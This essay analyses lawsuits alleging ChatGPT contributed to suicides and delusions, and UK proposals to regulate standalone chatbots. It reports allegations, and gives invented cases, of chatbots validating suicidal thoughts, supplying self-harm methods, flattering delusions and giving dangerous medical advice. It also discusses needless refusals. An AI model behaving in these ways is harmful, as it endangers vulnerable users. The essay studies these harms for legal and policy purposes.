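Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

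OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

Even if the figure of 100 is right, it doesn't show that the replies were safe, because a chatbot can give a crisis line's number and validate suicidal thoughts in the same message. A jury would need to consider the whole record, including what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

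Batt and Dinçer, who work for a group that brings such cases, report that claimants filed seven more suits in November 2025 (*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). One concerns Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. His family blames the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Across the cases, claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

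In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve cases, including Raine, as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

The coordination order settles how the cases proceed, not whether ChatGPT is defective. An April ruling in a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, was also procedural. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case while related state suits continued.

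The free speech defence has also returned in a suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, a widow, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn. The widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

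In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict gives claimants some encouragement because it shows that a jury can blame an online service's design for psychological harm, though the companies' services mostly carry other people's posts.

### When the user was already ill

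Causation may be the hardest thing for these claimants to prove, because many of them were unwell before the conversations began. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claimant with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Even the lawyers suing over Soelberg's death describe him, in the complaint quoted by Courthouse News, as "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly built.

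A user's earlier illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim. Courts in Britain and the United States generally hold that a careless defendant can't defend itself by arguing that a healthier person would have suffered less. In California, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but needn't be the only cause. The claimant must still show that the chatbot made a difference to the harm.

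General statistics may not be enough to prove that a chatbot caused a particular user's harm. Suppose that 100 people in a vulnerable group would have attempted suicide anyway, and that a chatbot raises the number to 150. The chatbot caused a third of the attempts, but on this evidence alone every claimant would fail, because each must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their attempt, and the chance is only one in three. If the number rose to 250, the chance would be 60% and every claimant could succeed. The research on chatbots and delusions can't yet provide such numbers.

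The chat log can make an individual case much stronger than average. A claimant could point to a method the chatbot supplied, or to a message discouraging a user who was about to tell a parent. Lawyers will also look for users with no earlier illness. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who it says had no history of mental health problems. If the evidence supports that, OpenAI will find it harder to use the defence it used against the Raines.

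### Does the platform shield cover a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". This is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. But anyone even partly responsible for creating the information counts as a provider of it.

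That wording makes the shield hard to apply to text that a chatbot wrote. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, concludes that the shield doesn't protect AI-generated content, and Google did not rely on it when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case. The claimants in the Florida shooting case similarly argue that ChatGPT is not a passive store of other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

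It is a weak defence for a company to argue that its model learned everything from text that other people wrote, because the same argument would excuse a newspaper columnist, who also learned from other people's writing. The defence is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and perhaps when the harmful material comes from a character that another user designed.

In Bouck, a case about advertising, one court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a social network's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court made no findings of fact and that other courts need not follow it.

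### Dividing responsibility between developer and provider

The Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without asking who had built it. That rule is the most convenient for customers because the airline's name is on the website.

In Garcia's case, the judge allowed claims against Google to proceed because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew about its dangers, according to Tech Justice Law, which worked on the case. Character.AI's two founders also remained defendants. These rulings were based on allegations, which were never tested because the case settled.

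The Munich court relied on Google's control over both the AI service and its algorithms. Often, different companies control the two. Marlow's provider, for example, rents its model from another firm. If Marlow isolated a pupil from friends only when the "older cousin" persona was on, the provider would be the obvious defendant. If the rented model behaved that way under a plain prompt, its developer could be liable too, though the provider might still be liable for using the model without testing it.

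The two firms can agree by contract who ultimately pays, but that normally wouldn't stop an injured pupil from suing either of them. Claimants will often prefer to sue the developer, since a small app company may be unable to pay.

### What lawsuits can and can't do

Lawsuits can also bring out evidence that a company would prefer to keep private, because American courts can make the parties hand over internal documents and have employees testify under oath before trial. These documents could show whether staff warned about sycophancy before a launch. Courts can also act quickly when the danger is immediate. In April 2026, a woman said that ChatGPT was fuelling her former boyfriend's delusions about her. A Californian judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked and hand over copies of his chats, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)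 reports.

Regulation can make liability claims easier. Four of the eight OpenAI cases compared in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) allege negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself help prove carelessness. A duty to assess risk also produces records that claimants can ask for. Without that duty, a company might avoid testing its chatbot for fear of creating evidence against itself.

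Lawsuits come after the harm, and the ChatGPT litigation could take years. A settlement may compensate a family without giving the public or other providers a finding about what went wrong. People with minor injuries seldom sue.

Court orders can also be too specific to prevent a chatbot's other false statements. The Munich order forbids Google from repeating specific claims about one publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google's overview had already changed before the judgment, and the order does not require Google's system to make fewer false statements about anyone else.

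## How should Britain regulate the chatbots that its law misses?

Courts mostly act after a chatbot has hurt someone. Ofcom can make a provider reduce the risk beforehand, but only if the Online Safety Act covers the service, and the Act's main duties don't apply to standalone chatbots. On 16 February 2026, a month after Ofcom began investigating X over Grok, the government said it would close this gap. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to move quickly and extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbot providers.

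Ten months later, providers of standalone chatbots still have no such duties. Parliament has given ministers the power to impose them, and a consultation on how to use it closes on 26 January 2027. Hardly anyone in this debate now defends this gap in the law, but participants disagree about which harms the new rules should cover and whether Ofcom or the criminal courts should enforce them.

### What section 216A allows

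Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a new section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of that Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are the crimes the Online Safety Act lists as especially serious, including terrorism, fraud, child sexual abuse and encouraging suicide.

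An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, no matter how little of its content is AI-generated. This covers both a standalone companion app and the social network that runs Sam's chatbot. Regulations could therefore apply to a chatbot's replies whether or not other users could see them.

Ministers can give these services the same duties on illegal content that social media and search services already have, including risk assessment, safety measures, complaints procedures and record-keeping. They can also make providers report child sexual abuse material, extend Ofcom's powers to investigate and fine, and exempt some kinds of service. The regulations could be stricter than the existing law in one respect, because they can apply a duty to all illegal content even where the equivalent duty on social media covers only priority offences.

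The second purpose matters because a fraudster can ask a chatbot for polite emails that appear to come from a bank, none of which is illegal to write. Regulations about "facilitation" could require the provider to consider what the emails are for.

Ministers can't use section 216A for content that is lawful but harmful to children. If a standalone chatbot gives a 14-year-old tips on hiding an eating disorder, its provider may still have no duty to protect her under the new rules, although a search service showing the same tips would. The government says it wants consistent protection across chatbots, but this power can provide that only for illegal content.

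Even encouragement of suicide is less straightforward than the government's announcements suggest, because the offence requires intention and the Act doesn't specify whose intention counts when a chatbot writes the words. Section 216A lets ministers amend the Act's provisions on bots, including section 59(12). They could probably use it to specify whose intention counts, or to require providers to judge a reply by its content alone. If they don't, a provider could argue that a chatbot reply encouraging suicide wasn't illegal content.

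The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains why ministers asked for a power to make regulations instead of putting detailed rules in the bill. It argues that chatbots need tailored duties because they work differently from search engines and social media, and that the government had not yet gathered the evidence to write those duties. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but members can normally only accept or reject them as a whole, so the regulations get weaker scrutiny than a bill would.

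### The December consultation

The government opened its consultation on 8 December 2026. It asks which services the rules should cover and what those services should have to do, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The services under consideration include generators of images, video and audio, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators to the list and reports that ministers are considering targeted exemptions.

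Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services, overseen by Ofcom. That seems wiser than stretching the definition of a user-to-user service. With a separate category, whether Ana or Ben "generated" a character's reply would no longer matter for illegal content, though it would still matter for content harmful to children.

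The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says that once the rules apply, providers would have to assess the risks of illegal content and act on their findings. They would face the same maximum fines as services already under the Act.

The exemptions may be the most important detail. A tool that only completes lines of code is an obvious candidate for exemption, since few people confide in one. Exempting small companies would be riskier, because many companion apps come from small firms and a lonely user can spend as many hours with an obscure app as with ChatGPT. It would be safer to base exemptions on what a service does than on how many people use it.

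The regulations also need to specify who the provider is when one company rents a model from another. Marlow's company chose the "older cousin" persona and the memory feature, but it can't retrain the model. If only the app company has duties, it will need at least test results and notice of updates from the model's developer.

Ministers plan to lay regulations in 2027. Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires them to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid a draft by then. Because the consultation is open until late January, they will almost certainly have to make that report.

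### Baroness Kidron's criminal offences

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted Parliament to write the rules itself. The House of Lords passed her amendments on 18 March 2026. One of them, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to:

- create or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatens public safety;
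- supply a chatbot without assessing the risk that it would produce such content;
- identify such a risk and make the chatbot public without taking steps to manage it.

The proposed offences carried a maximum sentence of five years in prison. For users under 18, they also covered content harmful to children, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Another amendment targeted coercive design, such as a bot that makes users feel guilty for ending a conversation. Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter, told the Lords that the package would also hold senior executives personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament.

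Kidron objected that the government's power dealt only with illegal harms and didn't define a chatbot, and officials had told her they meant to narrow its scope later. She also objected that it gave families no one to go to for help, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police have no perpetrator to pursue when a program has coerced a child. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports that 31 organisations and individuals backed her for similar reasons.

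She overstated some of her criticism. She told the Lords that Parliament would have no oversight of the regulations, though both Houses can reject them. She also said that enforcement so far had produced one fine of £55,000, whereas Katten had counted six fines under the Act by January. But her more serious complaint, that the power covers only illegal harms, was correct.

The weakest part of her own scheme was the first offence. As drafted, it didn't require the supplier to have known about the content or been careless. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so no company that answers a billion messages a day can promise that none will promote violence. Read literally, the offence could have made a supplier a criminal for one bad reply, despite years of testing. The other two offences were much more reasonable, since a company can control whether it assesses a risk and acts on what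 it finds.

Ministers objected that the amendments would miss image generators and AI toys such as Gabbo, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The objection looks right for image generators, because Kidron's definition required a system to mimic a human or human conversation. It is doubtful for toys under the March wording, since a toy that chats with a child seems to mimic human conversation.

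### Did the chatbot offence become law?

The Commons rejected the offences on 14 April, but *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that MPs supported criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent. Instead of Kidron's amendments, the government offered to report on its progress by the end of the year. Kidron called this "process not action" and, on 16 April, asked the Lords to insist on her version, according to Parallel Parliament.

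Legal summaries give conflicting accounts of what happened next. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act created an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. In June, RPC treated the amendments as still before Parliament, although the Act had received Royal Assent on 29 April.

The enacted text contradicts both. Section 249 provides for the progress report that the government offered instead of the offences. Like the ministerial power, it is in Part 17, which contains no offence of supplying a harmful chatbot. Clyde & Co may have been describing the bill as the Lords had amended it. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) describes narrower offences that did become law, on AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these may also have caused the confusion.

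Those narrower offences help explain Parliament's choice. A program built to undress people in photographs has almost no innocent use, so a ban does little harm. A general chatbot also helps people fill in tax forms and learn French, and its supplier usually doesn't want it to give harmful replies.

### Safety tests before release

A different approach would require a chatbot to meet a safety standard before release, as a car or toy must before it is sold. The minister Sarah Jones agreed in the April debate that chatbots needed "safety by design", as Parallel Parliament records, but section 216A requires no licence and sets no pass mark. Kidron's amendments came closer because they made assessment before release compulsory.

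A product test is attractive because it can measure behaviour that no criminal law forbids. A regulator could require simulated conversations lasting several weeks, with the chatbot's memory turned on, and count how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion or discouraged the user from seeing friends. The regulator wouldn't need to decide whether any single reply was illegal.

Setting the pass mark would be hard. If a regulator had used the *DelusionEval* scores for discouraging self-harm, a pass mark of 60% would have barred five of the six models compared earlier from the market, and a pass mark of 80% would have barred all six. The test wasn't designed as a legal standard, so a regulator would need a better measure.

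A chatbot also changes more often than a car does after it leaves the factory. A provider can edit the system prompt every week, and a full official test each time would either delay useful fixes or become a formality. It would be more workable to have providers run a published set of tests before launch and after each significant change, give Ofcom the results, and face unannounced tests of the live app. California's Adam's Law will require something close to the first of these steps from July 2027, though without a pass mark.

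### A law that doesn't depend on content spreading

Rei-Anderson's criticism, published on the website of CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, applies to the government's plan as well as the present Act. Parliament designed the Act around content that spreads from person to person. Section 216A removes the need for anyone else to see a reply, but it is still based on the idea that harm comes from identifiable pieces of bad content.

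Rei-Anderson has not drafted an alternative, but the obvious one is a duty based on harm from using the service. The provider would have to assess how its chatbot could foreseeably damage a user's health or safety, and take reasonable steps to prevent it, whether or not the chatbot's words are illegal. This resembles the duty an employer owes to staff.

Such a duty would be broad, and a cautious provider might make its chatbot useless for any painful subject. Parliament could limit the duty to serious harm and state that discussing suicide, illness or abuse is not in itself a breach. The duty would also need a new Act, because ministers' power over illegal content doesn't extend that far.

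### Powers over children's access

Ministers have a second set of powers that don't depend on content being illegal. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, passed in the same month, lets them restrict children's access to online services. They can also make rules on age verification and set the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to online services using their data, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use the two Acts together, in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026).

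The News International reports that forthcoming restrictions would ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and require breaks for under-18s. A break might have interrupted Sam's conversation at one in the morning, but it wouldn't have changed what the chatbot wrote when he came back. If the breaks depend on continuous use, as the reminders in several American states do, his short visits could fail to trigger them.

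The planned ban on social media for under-16s will probably not cover standalone chatbots. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) quotes a minister who told MPs in November that the ban would cover user-to-user platforms that let people post material and have an algorithm. A 14-year-old could therefore lose access to Instagram in spring 2027 but keep using a companion app. Nobody knows how many children would switch to companion apps, but the government should find out before the ban starts.

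In September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced further laws to protect children (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Major technology companies would have to build protections into children's devices, and apps used by children would have to stop them from accessing or sharing nude images. Nandy said Apple's and Google's voluntary commitments were a step in the right direction but didn't match the scale of the problem. These measures could stop a chatbot from showing a child an explicit picture, but they wouldn't affect text conversations.

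On 9 December, the day after the consultation opened, MPs and peers from several parties published an open letter calling for stronger regulation of AI services used by children and more consistent teaching about AI, according to PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026).

### Three conversations under each proposal

The proposals are easiest to compare on particular conversations. In each of these invented cases, the chatbot is a standalone app.

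In the first conversation, a user says he is thinking of killing himself, and the chatbot replies that nobody would miss him and helps him choose a method. In the second, a user comes to believe over six weeks that her neighbours are sending her messages through the street lights. The chatbot calls her observant and asks what the lights did last night. Each of its replies is lawful. In the third, the chatbot wrongly tells a man with epilepsy that he can safely stop his tablets for a week.

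| Proposal | Suicide encouraged | Delusion reinforced | False medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations under section 216A | Probably, at any age, if they deal with intention | No | No, unless it is part of a fraud |
| Kidron's content offences | Only if the user is under 18 | Not for adults; doubtful for children | Only for a child, and only if it also promotes something like self-harm |
| Kidron's ban on coercive design | Not by itself | Only if the chatbot used manipulative tactics | No |
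| Safety tests before release | Yes, if they include crisis conversations | Yes, if they include long conversations | Yes, if they include medical questions |
| Duty based on harm from use | Yes | Yes, if the harm was serious and foreseeable | Yes, on the same condition |
| Powers over children's access | Children only, by limiting use | Children only, by limiting use | Children only, by limiting use |

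"Yes" in the table means that the proposal would make the provider address the risk. It doesn't mean that the conversation would never happen.

Kidron's amendments were the tougher option for children, and campaigners presented them as tougher overall. But the adult offences concerned terrorism, violence, national security and public safety, so they would probably not have applied to a chatbot that encouraged a 23-year-old to kill himself, whereas section 216A can cover his case. The offences would also rarely have applied to dangerous medical advice, although Kidron told the Lords that her inbox was filling with cases that included it.

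No proposal that starts from forbidden content covers the delusion case. Ministers cannot use section 216A to amend the Act's definition of harm, but they don't need to, because the definition already includes cumulative harm. The case is missed because the harm would have to come from illegal content, and the woman's chatbot never produced any. She might benefit indirectly if the provider noticed the delusions while testing long conversations for encouragement of suicide, but it would have no duty to act on them.

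False medical advice is harder to legislate for, because providers could not meet a general duty to be accurate. A narrower rule could require them to test for errors likely to cause serious injury and to reduce them. It could sensibly start with errors about doses, drug interactions and stopping treatment.

The government should therefore make the section 216A regulations without waiting for a better law. It already has the power, and the regulations would cover the worst replies to users of any age. But they can't deal with the second and third conversations, so it would be misleading to say they close the gap. To cover those conversations, Parliament would need to require providers to assess and reduce serious harm from the use of their chatbots, with long-conversation tests as the main evidence of compliance.

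### Privacy and over-caution

Any duty to prevent harmful replies gives providers a reason to read more private conversations. Ofcom can also issue notices dealing with terrorism and child sexual abuse content, and section 216A lets ministers extend that power to AI services. The power's application to messaging apps has been one of the most disputed parts of the Act.

The comparison with messaging is imperfect because a messaging company can carry a conversation between two friends without reading it, while a chatbot provider's computers have to process every message to answer it. The provider intrudes more when it stores the conversation, shows it to staff or passes it to the police. Regulations could limit those steps and let providers use tests on simulated users as their main evidence of compliance. Some monitoring would still be necessary, since these tests can't detect when a real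 user is in danger.

Paige Collings and Jillian York, in a July article collected under Techdirt's *online safety act* tag, object to the under-16 ban because users of all ages would have to prove their age, and no reliable method of checking everyone's age protects their privacy. This is a strong argument against rules that apply only to children, but a much weaker one against the section 216A duties, because illegal content is illegal whoever reads it, so the provider needn't know the user's age.

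Smith lists over-removal of users' content among the common complaints about the Act. The chatbot equivalent is a refusal to discuss anything that sounds risky. This can leave someone who wanted to talk about suicide with only a phone number, though it doesn't silence them as deleting a post would. Ofcom could guard against unnecessary refusals by requiring providers to measure them as well as dangerous replies.

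### Open models

Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it at home. Section 216A applies to internet services, so it would cover a company that offers such a model through an app or website but not a copy running offline on someone's laptop. Kidron's offences went further, because "create, supply, or otherwise make available" could cover the developer who published the model. That developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded, or see or change the system prompts that other people write.

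It is fairer to put the duties on the company that runs the service for the public, since it controls the persona, memory and filters. This leaves a gap, because a teenager with a decent computer could themselves run a model like the small one in *DelusionEval* that rarely discouraged self-harm. But the people most at risk of an escalating dialogue mostly use popular apps that are quick to install, so regulating those apps would still protect most of them.

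### Can anyone enforce it?

Most large chatbot providers are American. Section 216A lets regulations apply to foreign services with links to the UK, and Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that ignores it. But Smith notes that US politicians already say British and European online safety laws overreach. Criminal charges against an executive in California would be even harder to pursue. This supports Lord Hanson's reply to Kidron, on behalf of the government, that the dispute was about what would be "effective and enforceable".

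Families may care less about fines than about having somewhere to turn for help. MPs backed a rule that would let a person shown in an intimate image report it and have it removed within 48 hours. A chatbot conversation needs a different remedy, because by the time a parent finds it there is nothing left to take down. The parent might want the provider to pause the account, preserve the record and explain what happened. None of the government's announced plans includes this remedy.

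Preserving the record matters most after a death. Under section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act, which is mostly not yet in force, coroners in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom of most deaths of children aged 5 to 17 within five working days. Ofcom can then order services popular with children to keep the child's data. But the government's memorandum says the rules for these automatic notices can name only kinds of regulated service, so they can't include a standalone companion app. The regulations could fix this by making AI services regulated services, which section 216A expressly allows.

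The hardest objection for the government to answer is that its approach is too slow. Ofcom told a Lords committee that it has to consult, gather evidence, consider human rights and hear from companies before it acts, and Smith argues that a law requiring dozens of regulatory documents was always likely to take years. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its duties on illegal content took effect 17 months later. If Parliament approved the chatbot regulations in July 2027 and Ofcom needed another 17 months, the duties would begin in December 2028, almost three years after the government promised to move quickly. Ofcom could shorten the wait by adapting its existing codes and drafting the new guidance while Parliament considers the regulations.
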